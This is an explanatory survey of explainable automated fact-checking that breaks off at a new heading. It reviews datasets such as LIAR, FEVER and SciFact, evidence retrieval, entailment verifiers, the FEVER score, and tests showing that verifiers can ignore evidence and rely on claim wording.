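# Explainable fact-checking: systems that return a verdict with the evidence for it

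## Why a verdict needs evidence

An automated fact-checking system takes a claim, such as a sentence from a politician's speech, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be true or false, a grade in between, or a label for claims that cannot be settled with the available information. An explainable system also returns evidence, in the form of passages from documents that a reader can open and compare with the claim. Journalists at fact-checking organisations do this work by hand, and a single claim can take them hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2022). Some early systems learned only from the journalists' ratings, without the documents behind them.

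### A classifier that returns only a label

*Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) presents LIAR, a dataset of 12,836 short political statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, taken from the American fact-checking website PolitiFact. PolitiFact's editors had rated each statement on a six-step scale: pants on fire, false, barely true, half true, mostly true, true. Wang added facts about the speaker, including party, job, home state and a count of the speaker's earlier ratings. A classifier trained on LIAR predicts the rating from only the statement and, in some versions, the facts about the speaker.

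A program that always guesses the most common rating gets 20.8% of the 1,283 test statements right. Wang's best text-only model, a neural network that picks up short runs of words, reached 27.0%. Adding all the speaker data raised accuracy to 27.4%, or about five more statements rated correctly. Adding only one kind of speaker data lowered accuracy below 27.0%.

Later models did better on LIAR, largely because they had more information about the speaker. *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (Oshikawa, Qian and Wang, 2018) lists one network that scored 25.5% from the text and 41.5% with the speaker data. Another reached 45.7% after its developers replaced LIAR's record of each speaker's past ratings with a larger one. That network's attention scores, a rough sign of how much weight a network gives each input, were higher for the speaker's record than for the statement.

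One LIAR entry shows the problem with judging a statement by the speaker's record. The Texas politician Rick Perry said in a radio interview that a wall on the Mexican border would take years to build, and PolitiFact rated the statement true. Perry's record in LIAR includes 30 ratings of "false" and 18 of "pants on fire". A model that relies on the record could therefore rate the statement too low, even though none of those ratings has any bearing on how long a wall takes to build. The record's counts also include the rating of the statement being tested, so Wang told users to subtract it first. Otherwise, the model's input contains part of the answer.

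Wording and topic can mislead a classifier in the same way. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) collected 1,957 newer PolitiFact statements and had three annotators judge whether each was clear enough to check. ("The senator said the earth is flat" is impossible to check without knowing which senator.) They then tested how well RoBERTa-large, a language model they had trained on LIAR, labelled the statements true or false. It was right on 79.4% of the checkable statements and 83.6% of the impossible ones. A model that assessed the content should do worse where the content is missing, as GPT-4 did in the same test, falling from 91.0% to 71.0%. Nearly three quarters of the statements had one of the two lowest ratings, which raises the accuracy of any model that tends to answer "false". But RoBERTa's macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts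 rare labels as heavily as common ones, was also higher on the impossible statements, at 0.715 compared with 0.573. The most likely explanation, which Pelrine and colleagues suggest, is that the model had picked up patterns peculiar to PolitiFact's statements.

If a model returns only the label "barely true", the reader has no source passage to check. The reader also can't tell whether the model had good grounds or was swayed by the speaker's party. A politician who wants to contest the rating can't point to a misread figure or missing context, because the output doesn't show what the model relied on.

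### Verdicts from memory

Unlike the LIAR classifiers, large language models retain many facts from their training text. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, or numerical weights. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) use it as the only basis for a verdict. Given the claim "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", their method computes a score such as 0.98 from the activity in the model's middle layers. They avoid searching for documents because it can add several seconds per claim and irrelevant results can lead to a wrong verdict.

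This argument is fair when software has to screen thousands of sentences and nobody will read the reasons for its verdicts. But a reader can't check a score of 0.98 any more easily than a label of "barely true". Guo and colleagues argue that systems of this kind make justification impossible. That slightly overstates the case, since a language model can always write an explanation afterwards, but that explanation isn't based on a document the reader could consult.

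Language models have also been poor at judging political claims from memory. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen models from late 2024 and early 2025 on PolitiFact's six ratings. Given only the claim and the speaker, the standard models scored a macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The best of them reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact articles. The models are no longer current, and the 0.90 probably overstates how well they judge claims from evidence, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict, which a model could copy.

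An earlier experiment by Pelrine and colleagues gives some idea of how much of the gain came from copying the verdict. On the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false, GPT-4 scored 0.986 with the full PolitiFact article and 0.907 with the final verdict removed. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the final verdict, although an article written to debunk a claim also reveals its conclusion in other places. In any case, a new claim has no fact-check yet, so a system has to find its own evidence.

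### What fact-checkers publish with a verdict

Professional fact-checkers treat the verdict as the end of an argument that readers should be able to follow. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out the standards that members of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) agree to. Members identify the source of all significant evidence, with links where possible, so that readers can repeat the work. They present the evidence that appears to support a claim as well as the evidence against it, publish their methods, and correct their mistakes openly. PolitiFact prints a list of sources with every rating and adds a short summary of the main points for people in a hurry.

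LIAR includes a claim by Donald Trump that gross domestic product had been "below zero" in the last quarter, and that it is never below zero. PolitiFact rated the claim "pants on fire" and explained that growth in gross domestic product had been below zero 42 times over 68 years, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Unlike the label alone, the explanation lets a reader look up the figures, see that the editors took "gross domestic product" to mean its growth, and dispute that interpretation if it seems unfair to the speaker.

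PolitiFact supplied an analysis and links to documents for every statement, but the LIAR dataset left out the evidence the fact-checkers had used, as Kotonya and Toni (2020) point out in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*.

### The four steps of an automated system

Systems that do use evidence follow much the same steps as journalists. They choose a claim worth checking, retrieve evidence, predict a verdict and justify it. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2024) follow the claim "The director of the film 'Legend' is English" through these steps in *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking*.

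The first step selects this sentence because someone could verify it and might care about the answer. It would reject an opinion such as "cubist art is beautiful". The second step retrieves two passages, one naming Brian Helgeland as the director of *Legend* and one stating that he holds only United States citizenship. The third step compares the claim with the passages and predicts "false". The last step writes a justification, in this case that Helgeland is American and not English.

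Even in this small example, citizenship does not quite settle whether a person is English, since someone can be born in England and hold only an American passport. The verdict depends on the assumption that citizenship and being English go together. Guo and colleagues say a justification should state such assumptions and show how the evidence leads to the verdict, so they consider a bare list of retrieved passages a weak justification.

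Much research on automated fact-checking has skipped evidence retrieval. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, cite a count in which only 31% of the papers that aimed to automate fact-checking included any method for it.

### Comparing a claim with a passage

The third step usually uses entailment prediction. A model, here called the verifier, takes a passage and a claim as input and predicts whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. An invented example of a claim is "Marsh Lane Library opened before 1950."

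| Passage | Relation to the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Marsh Lane Library admitted its first readers in March 1938." | Supports | A library that has readers is open, and 1938 is before 1950. |
| "Marsh Lane Library opened in the autumn of 1961." | Refutes | A library that opened in 1961 did not open before 1950. |
| "The council approved plans for Marsh Lane Library in 1936." | Neither | The plans may have waited for decades. |

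The planning passage is the hard one to classify because it concerns the right building and gives a date before 1950, so a verifier that matches topics and numbers will mistake it for support. If retrieval finds only passages like this, the correct verdict is "not enough information". FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, made that a standard label.

The first two passages cannot both be true, and entailment prediction cannot establish which one is, because it only determines what follows from a text. Many systems avoid the problem by searching only a source that their developers trust, such as Wikipedia. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because many systems do not check the evidence itself.

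Checking a real claim often takes more than one passage of evidence. To check a claim about the citizenship of the director of the film *Legend*, for example, a system needs both the sentence that names the director and the one that gives that person's citizenship. The simplest approach is to join the passages into a single text before passing it to the verifier. More elaborate systems use a separate component to weigh and combine the passages.

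### Finding the passages

A verifier can only work with what retrieval finds. The oldest approach matches words, and its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage *d* a score for a claim *c* by adding up a contribution from each word *t* of the claim:

$$\text{score}(c,d)=\sum_{t\in c}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

*f*(*t*,*d*) is how many times the word occurs in the passage. IDF is larger for rare words, so "Marsh" counts for more than "before". The fraction makes each repetition of a word count for less than the one before it, and it corrects for passages longer than the average length *L*. The constants *k*₁ and *b* set the strength of these two effects. BM25 is fast and matches names well, but it misses paraphrases. For the library claim, it ranks the 1961 passage first because that passage contains the word "opened". The 1938 passage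 and the planning passage tie, since each shares only the library's name with the claim.

Dense retrieval can find passages that paraphrase the claim. A neural network turns the claim and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the claim's. "Admitted its first readers" can now match "opened". The weakness is that passages about two different libraries may also have similar vectors. DeVerna and colleagues used dense retrieval to search 24,451 summaries of fact-checks, and the right one was among the top three 96% of the time. This was an easy test, since the right summary discussed the exact claim they were searching with.

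Hybrid retrieval runs both searches and merges the two lists. A common method scores each passage 1/(60 + rank) in each list and adds the scores, which favours passages that rank high in both.

A slower model then reranks the top few dozen passages, processing each one together with the claim. This lets it distinguish passages that bear on the opening date from those that merely mention the library. The distinction matters because ordinary search engines are designed to find relevant passages, and a relevant passage may not help decide the claim.

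### Sufficiency, evidence dependence and plausibility

When a system shows evidence with its verdict, people tend to ask whether the evidence is "good", which can mean three things. Sufficiency means a reader could reach the verdict from the evidence alone. Evidence dependence means the system's verdict would change if someone removed or altered the evidence. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader, however the system produced it.

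Suppose a language model's training text included the library's opening date, and the model answers "supported" from memory. A separate search then finds the 1938 passage, and the system prints it under the verdict. The verdict is correct, the passage is accurate, and a reader could infer the verdict from the passage, so the evidence is both sufficient and plausible. But the model never used the passage, so the verdict would still be "supported" if the passage said 1958 instead of 1938. This becomes a problem when the model's memory is wrong about another claim and the search still finds a passage that seems to support the verdict.

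Now suppose that a verifier returns "supported" when given only the planning passage from 1936, and "not enough information" without it. The verdict depends on the evidence, but the evidence is insufficient. Plausibility is distinct from both dependence and sufficiency. A fluent paragraph about the library's long service to the town may persuade a hurried reader even if it contains no dates. A page of old loan records may prove the claim but fail to convince someone who cannot read them.

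Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a related distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, one component of a system makes a decision and a second, trained on human-written explanations, generates an explanation for it. The explanation will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the first component reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the decision has legal consequences.

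Evidence dependence is a narrower property than faithfulness, and a verdict can depend on evidence for bad reasons. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, trained models on political fact-checking datasets and found that the models usually did best when they read the evidence without the claim. Such a model depends entirely on its evidence, but it cannot be comparing that evidence with a claim it has not read. Faithfulness in the full sense is harder to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains.

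## FEVER and SciFact: claims checked against marked sentences

Sufficiency is easier to measure than evidence dependence, because annotators can mark in advance which sentences settle a claim. A program can then compare those sentences with the ones a system returns. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) made this comparison routine in 2018 with claims about Wikipedia articles. SciFact followed in 2020 with claims from biomedical research.

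### How annotators built FEVER

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released *FEVER*, a set of 185,445 claims to be checked against a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. They sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and gave them one at a time to annotators, who wrote short claims that each stated a single fact from the sentence. Plain paraphrases would have been trivial to check, so annotators could also use the opening sentences of any pages the sentence linked to.

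The annotators then altered their claims by rewording them, negating them, making them more general or specific, or replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing. Negation proved difficult because most people just added "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the annotation software to discourage this.

In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information (NEI). For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that justified the choice. Under their guideline, which was close to the definition of sufficiency, someone with only the selected sentences should have strong reason to believe the claim, or stronger reason to disbelieve it.

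FEVER's annotators had to label claims without using what they knew or assumed about the world, which is hard to do. In one example from the guidelines, the claim is "Shakira is Canadian". A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute this on its own, because a person can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is NEI (not enough info) unless Wikipedia has more explicit evidence. When five people labelled the same claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for a task that included finding the evidence.

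Most of the claims are simple. About 17% need several sentences in combination, and 12% need sentences from more than one page.

### One claim through the original pipeline

One of the harder claims is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The annotators marked two sentences as evidence, and both are needed to verify the claim. One, from the page on the 1992 Los Angeles riots, gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for them and places them in Los Angeles County. The other, from the county's page, gives its rank by population.

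Thorne and colleagues' baseline system starts by retrieving documents. It scores every page with TF-IDF, a simpler relative of BM25, using single words and word pairs, and keeps the best five pages. The name "Rodney King" should bring up the riots page easily, but the county page is harder to find because the claim never mentions Los Angeles. For 55.3% of the development claims that needed evidence, the five pages contained a complete set of it. Keeping a hundred pages would have raised this to 86.6%, but would have left far more sentences to sift.

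The system then ranks the sentences on the five pages by the same kind of word matching and keeps the top five. These included a complete set of evidence for only 44.2% of the claims that needed it, so the verifier had incomplete evidence for the rest.

To predict entailment, the system joins the five sentences into one text and passes it to a neural network that aligns words in the claim with words in the evidence. If the text includes both marked sentences, the network should predict "supported". If it includes only the riots sentence, it gives the county where the riots took place but not the county's population, so NEI would be the sensible answer, although the scoring program would count it as wrong. The system then returns its verdict with the five sentences.

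Annotators had marked no evidence for claims labelled "not enough information" (NEI), so Thorne and colleagues had to find sentences to pair with those claims when training the verifier. They tried a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia, and a sentence from the page that the search ranked highest. In a test that supplied the marked evidence for the other claims, the verifier trained on random sentences was more accurate, at 88.0% against 80.8%. In the full pipeline, with correct evidence required, the system trained on random sentences scored 23.5% and the one trained on sentences from the top-ranked page scored 32.6%. A verifier trained only on irrelevant text for NEI claims tends to treat any related sentence as grounds for a verdict.

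Newer models also have this weakness. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained newer verifiers on SciFact and tested them on 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that related evidence was insufficient. After training with random sentences, the main model recognised 22% of these cases and labelled 57% "supported". Training with near misses raised the share it recognised to 69%. A high score on NEI claims may therefore mean only that a model can spot an off-topic passage.

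### The FEVER score

Plain accuracy gives full credit for a correct guess. The FEVER score gives credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if the system also returned a complete set of reference evidence:

$$\text{FEVER score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i=y_i\ \text{ and }\ \left(y_i=\text{NEI}\ \text{ or }\ E\subseteq\hat{E}_i\ \text{for some}\ E\in R_i\right)\right]$$

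*N* is the number of claims, *y* the reference label and *ŷ* the system's label. *Ê* is the set of sentences the system returned, and the scoring program uses at most five of them. *R* contains the alternative sets of reference evidence for the claim, and the system needs to return only one complete set. The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The following invented predictions concern the Marsh Lane Library, with letters standing for sentences about it.

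| Claim | Reference label and evidence | System's output | Label correct | FEVER credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library opened before 1950. | Supported: A, or B | Supported: B and four irrelevant sentences | Yes | 1 |
| The library's architect was born in Leeds. | Supported: C with D | Supported: C | Yes | 0 |
| The library has never closed. | Refuted: E | Refuted: F | Yes | 0 |
| The library is the busiest in the county. | NEI | NEI | Yes | 1 |
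| The library has three floors. | Refuted: G | Supported: G | No | 0 |

Label accuracy is four out of five, or 80%, and the FEVER score is two out of five, or 40%. The architect claim fails because C names the architect but only D gives the birthplace. The claim that the library never closed fails for a less satisfactory reason, which is that no annotator marked F. If E records a closure during the war and F records one for repairs in 1974, F refutes the claim just as well as E.

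The opening-date claim gets full credit even though four of the five evidence sentences are irrelevant. A reader would have to look through all five to find the useful one, and the score doesn't measure that effort.

### From the first baseline to later systems

On FEVER's original test set, the baseline labeled 50.91% of claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return a complete set of marked evidence. For about 19 claims in every 100, it gave the right label without that evidence. The test set has equal numbers of the three labels, so a program that answers "not enough info" (NEI) to everything scores 33.33%, slightly more than the baseline's 31.87%.

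Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, reported the results of a public competition on a separate test set. The baseline scored 27.45%. Of the 23 teams, 19 beat the baseline, although eight scored less than they would have by answering "not enough info" (NEI) to every claim. The winner, UNC-NLP, scored 64.21%, with a label accuracy of 68.21%. The gap between its two scores was four points, compared with 21 for the baseline on the same claims.

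Much of the winner's improvement came from better searching. UNC-NLP matched keywords in the claim with page titles and used page-view statistics to rank the candidates. A neural network trained on the marked evidence then chose the sentences and passed them to the verifier with its relevance scores. The results also showed that the measure does little to penalise extra sentences. The runner-up, from University College London, scored 62.52% although only 22% of its returned sentences matched marked evidence. Papelo's sentences matched 92% of the time, but the team found a complete set of evidence for only half the claims and came fourth.

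Scores rose in the following years, partly because systems began using pretrained encoders such as BERT, which learn from large amounts of ordinary text before they are trained on labelled claims. An early system of this kind judged each evidence sentence separately, combined the results by simple rules, and scored 69.66%.

The other change was to reason over several sentences together. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2019) treated the sentences as points in a network, let information pass between them before predicting the verdict, and scored 67.10%. For the riots claim, such a model can connect the county in one sentence with the population rank in the other. In *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) refined how the model weighs sentences and the words within them, and scored 70.38%.

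Larger encoders later got better results with simpler systems by reading all the sentences as one text. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) used mostly standard components and tuned each one carefully. It scored 77.70%, with a label accuracy of 80.24%, the best result on FEVER as of March 2023. Following hyperlinks from the sentences it had already found raised the share of development claims with the right evidence among the top five sentences from 92.0% to 94.4%. The riots claim, for example, needs a link from the riots page to the county's page.

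DeHaven and Scott also tested how much it helped to read the evidence sentences together. With a smaller encoder, a version that read them together scored 76.69%, while one that judged each sentence separately and then combined the predictions scored 76.09%. The difference is small because so few FEVER claims need more than one sentence of evidence. FEVER is therefore a weak test of whether a system can combine evidence, even though researchers used it to develop methods for doing so.

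### SciFact and its rationales

Checking a scientific claim takes specialist knowledge, which makes a dataset the size of FEVER impractical. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, produced SciFact, which has 1,409 claims and 5,183 research abstracts. They started from citation sentences, in which one paper describes a finding from another. Claim writers turned these into statements about a single finding without seeing the cited abstract, so the claims did not simply borrow its wording. The writers' expertise varied, although SciFact is usually described as "expert-written". They included researchers in scientific language processing, graduate students and fifteen undergraduates in the life sciences.

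Papers mostly cite findings correctly, so few false claims can be collected from them. To get refuted claims, an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of existing claims, avoiding giveaways such as "not". Annotators then compared each claim with the abstracts cited in the original sentence and labelled each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or lacking information. When an abstract supported or refuted the claim, they also marked rationales, which are minimal groups of sentences that justify the label when read in the context of the abstract.

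SciFact's labels describe how a claim relates to one abstract, not whether the claim is true. Wadden and colleagues considered it infeasible to judge truth, which would take a team of experts and a systematic review of the literature. SciFact's aim is more modest than FEVER's, and more sensible for a field in which studies disagree.

Even a single sentence can be hard to interpret. One SciFact claim is "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", and the abstract reports that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extends their lives. To check this claim, a system has to link *Drosophila* to fruit flies. For another claim, about bariatric surgery and diabetes, it has to interpret a hazard ratio of 9.29 for the resolution of diabetes as an improvement. The first SciFact system made mistakes on claims of both kinds.

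That system, VeriSci, found three abstracts by word matching, picked out rationale sentences with one model and passed only those to a second model for the label. Wadden and colleagues measured it with F1, which combines precision (how much of the output is correct) with recall (how much of the correct material appears in the output). An abstract counted as correct only if the label was right and the returned sentences, three at most, included a complete rationale. VeriSci scored 46.5 out of 100 when it had to find the abstracts and 72.7 when it was given the right ones. On SciFact's stricter measure, which lowers the score for every unnecessary sentence, it scored 39.5 and 60.6.

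Training on FEVER before SciFact raised label accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%, mostly by correcting cases that a model trained on SciFact alone had wrongly labeled as having too little information. It did not improve the selection of rationale sentences, where scientific vocabulary matters more.

### Choosing the rationale and the verdict together

An advantage of a pipeline like VeriSci's is that the verdict can depend only on the selected sentences, because the second model receives only those sentences from the abstract. But a sentence may be unclear without its context. *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the claim "Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms". The rationale is a sentence reporting no evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen. It doesn't mention COVID-19, and only an earlier sentence in the abstract makes the connection.

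Their model, also named MultiVerS, reads the claim, the title and the entire abstract at once. It uses an encoder designed for long texts and places a marker after each sentence. From the encoding of each marker, one part of the network predicts whether the sentence belongs to a rationale. From a marker at the start, which has access to the whole text, another part predicts the label. Training minimises the errors of both parts together:

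$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

The constant λ sets how much the rationale errors count. The trained model first predicts the claim's label. If the label is NEI, it returns no rationale. Otherwise it returns every sentence with a rationale score above 0.5, or the highest-scoring sentence if there are none.

MultiVerS reached an F1 of 72.5 for labelled abstracts on SciFact when correct rationales were not required. VerT5erini, a pipeline with more than ten times as many parameters, scored 68.2. Because MultiVerS reads the whole abstract, its verdict may rest on a sentence outside the rationale it returns. A reader can still judge whether the rationale is sufficient, but can no longer assume that the verdict was based on it.

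Pipelines trained on extracted rationales can apparently learn to give verdicts on insufficient evidence, and the benchmark gives them credit for doing so. Wadden and colleagues examined 128 SciFact examples, 82 with rationales that make sense in isolation and 46 with rationales that need the rest of the abstract. One such pipeline scored 90.7 on the first group and 70.0 on the second. When a model trained on whole abstracts was given only the rationales, it scored 23.1 on the second group, mainly because it often answered, rightly, that the sentences did not settle the claim.

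The same study compared two human annotators on 151 claim–abstract pairs. Scored against the first annotator's answers, the second got 89.1 on labelled abstracts but only 67.4 on the exact sentences. MultiVerS, given the right abstracts, scored 80.9 on abstracts and 75.0 on sentences. People largely agree on what an abstract implies but less on which sentences best show it, so when a model beats the human sentence score, that mostly reflects how well it has learned the annotators' habits.

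### Searching half a million abstracts

SciFact's collection is tiny compared with the scientific literature. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) took 279 of its test claims and enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts. Because nobody could read every abstract for every claim, annotators checked only the 250 predictions that each of four existing systems was most confident about. Of the 732 claim–abstract pairs in the combined list, 251 contained evidence.

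All the systems did much worse than on the original SciFact, with F1 falling by between 16 and 32 points. MultiVerS fell from 72.5 to 52.4 because it missed much of the evidence, though it remained precise. VerT5erini fell from 68.2 to 36.4. It still found two thirds of the evidence, but it also returned so many irrelevant abstracts that only a quarter of its output was correct. Wadden and colleagues attribute the difference to MultiVerS's training on twenty irrelevant abstracts for every relevant one, which made it more selective. VerT5erini was trained without these extra examples.

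Some evidence in the larger collection also didn't fit the labels neatly. Most abstracts about the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer refuted it, but one reported a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Annotators examined 206 pairs of claims and abstracts for such mismatches, and in 91 the abstract was narrower or broader than the claim, or concerned something closely related. Of the 81 claims with at least two evidence abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence, often because of these mismatches. A verdict of "supported" alone would mislead a reader in these cases, and the researchers suggest that systems could also rewrite the claim to match what the abstract found, for example by limiting it to thyroid cancer.

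### Where the benchmarks stand in 2025 and 2026

The FEVER workshop's 2025 competition used AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, instead of the workshop's own dataset, according to the winning team's paper, *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). Researchers still use the older datasets, usually as one test among several. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a 2019 successor to FEVER whose claims were meant to fool existing systems. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) treats SciFact and SciFact-Open as the starting point for work on scientific claims. *OpenFC* (2026) includes a version of SciFact with only two labels among its six test sets.

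Language models do fairly well on such reduced versions. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) supplied the documents and left out the NEI claims. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled 96.2% of FEVER claims correctly after ordinary training on FEVER. It also labelled 90.0% of SciFact claims correctly without any training on SciFact, although it often kept its verdict after the researchers had removed the evidence. Their "strict accuracy" of 93.9% on FEVER requires just one reference sentence and involves no search through Wikipedia, so it isn't comparable with the 77.70% that DeHaven and Scott reported.

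### Claims written to be checked

FEVER's claims are a poor sample of what people want checked. Each began as a sentence in the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, so a relevant page nearly always exists and often uses the same words. The guidelines ruled out pronouns and cautious phrases such as "it is reported that", and Thorne and colleagues excluded the 6.6% of claims that annotators found too vague. Some models also do well without reading any evidence, because a claim's wording can indicate its label.

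Claims that circulate in public are messier than FEVER's. PolitiFact, for example, had to interpret Donald Trump's statement about gross domestic product before it could check it, and nothing in FEVER prepares a system to do this. Wadden and colleagues call FEVER's claims "synthetic" and SciFact's "natural". The word "natural" is fair for SciFact's supported claims but less so for the refuted ones, many of which an expert wrote for the dataset. Scientists' citation sentences are also very different from health rumours on social media.

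*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC also assume clean and complete evidence, so good results on them don't show how well a verifier handles the damaged or partial text it may meet in practice.

### Valid evidence that nobody marked

Annotators had to find enough evidence to settle a claim, and with two or three minutes per claim, they had little time to look for more. To check what they had missed, Thorne and colleagues took 1% of the data and asked more experienced annotators to search all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence, without a suggested time limit. The regular annotators had marked 72% of those sentences. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", one experienced annotator added 34 sentences, most of them entries from a list of films.

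A system gets no credit for returning a sentence the annotators didn't mark, even if a reader would accept it as evidence. When Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the baseline's apparent errors, they found new evidence in 22% of them. Part of the drop in the baseline's accuracy when evidence is required therefore came from incomplete annotation, not from the system.

Missing evidence can also make the label wrong. After the 2018 competition, volunteers reviewed evidence that the teams' systems had returned for 618 claims. They found 308 new sets of evidence for supported and refuted claims, and 87 NEI claims that the new evidence settled. The reviewed claims were ones that systems had got wrong, so such errors are probably rarer in FEVER as a whole. SciFact has a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues selected 250 claim–passage pairs in which, according to SciFact's annotations, the passage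 should not have been enough to settle the claim. Human reviewers rejected 10.8% of the pairs because the passage did settle the claim, or was ambiguous or otherwise invalid.

Deng and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by having three language models search FEVER's documents for unmarked evidence, then adding the sentences that most of the models chose. This is cheap, but the reference evidence then depends on the output of the kind of system it is supposed to test.

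SciFact-Open uses pooling, in which systems supply candidate evidence and people make the final decision on it. This method still favours the systems that supply the candidates. Wadden and colleagues recalculated each system's score as if annotators had never checked that system's own predictions. Three of the four scores fell by about 15%, including VerT5erini's, which fell from 36.4 to 30.5. A new system faces the same disadvantage, because any evidence that only it finds will count as an error. The researchers therefore recommend comparing new systems with these lower scores.

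## VitaminC and claim-only tests: verifiers that ignore the evidence

The FEVER score checks that a system returned the right verdict and the right sentences, but not that the verifier used those sentences to reach the verdict. One test is to train a model on claims and labels alone. If it predicts the labels well, either the wording of the claims reveals the label or the model learned the facts in earlier training.

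Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested BERT on FEVER claims without giving it any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, while giving every claim the same label would have scored 33.3%. The classifier from the team that won the 2018 competition used evidence and scored only about eight points higher than BERT.

### How a claim gives away its label

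FEVER's annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, and many of them reached for a negation. To find out which phrases gave the label away, Schuster and colleagues ranked the word sequences in the claims by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here *p*(*l*|*w*) is how often a claim has label *l* when it contains the phrase *w*, and *p*(*l*) is how common the label is overall. A phrase that occurs twice may go with one label by accident, so the factor *p*(*w*,*l*), which is larger for frequent phrases, keeps such cases low in the ranking. These are some of the two-word phrases at the top of the list for refuted claims:

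| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| only ever | 86% | 82% |

The same annotation process produced both sets, so a model that learns "failed to means refuted" in training scores points for it in testing.

Some of BERT's 61.7% could also have come from facts it had already learned from Wikipedia. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of an older model, InferSent. One started from word vectors learned on general text, which carry some knowledge of the world, and scored 57.3%. The other started from random vectors and scored 54.1%. For InferSent at least, previously learned facts therefore explain little of the result.

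A claim-only score shows how accurately a verifier can label claims without evidence, but not how often an ordinary verifier ignores the evidence it is given. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER from the claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. The evidence clearly helped a great deal, but we can't tell from the 88.9% which claims the model would have labelled the same way whatever the evidence contained. Finding out requires a test in which the claim alone is not enough to predict the label.

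### The Symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues built such a test from 239 FEVER claim-evidence pairs, including one with the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor. For each pair, they wrote a second claim and a second evidence sentence that stated a contrary fact. They then paired the original claim with the new evidence and the new claim with the original evidence.

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
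|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor. | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor. | Refutes | Supports |

Every claim now appears once with each label, and so does every evidence sentence. A model that reads only the claim or only the evidence can therefore label at most 50% of the 956 pairs correctly. Two annotators who relabelled 285 of the pairs agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time, so the pairs are not confusing to people.

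On FEVER's own supported and refuted claims, the 2018 winner's classifier scored 81.8% and BERT scored 86.2%. On the newly written pairs they scored 58.7% and 58.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Give-away phrases probably account for most of the drop. Memorized facts may also contribute, because a model that has learned that Tim Roth is English could reject a passage describing him as American. In both cases, the verdict isn't based on the passage a reader would see with it.

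### Reweighting the training examples

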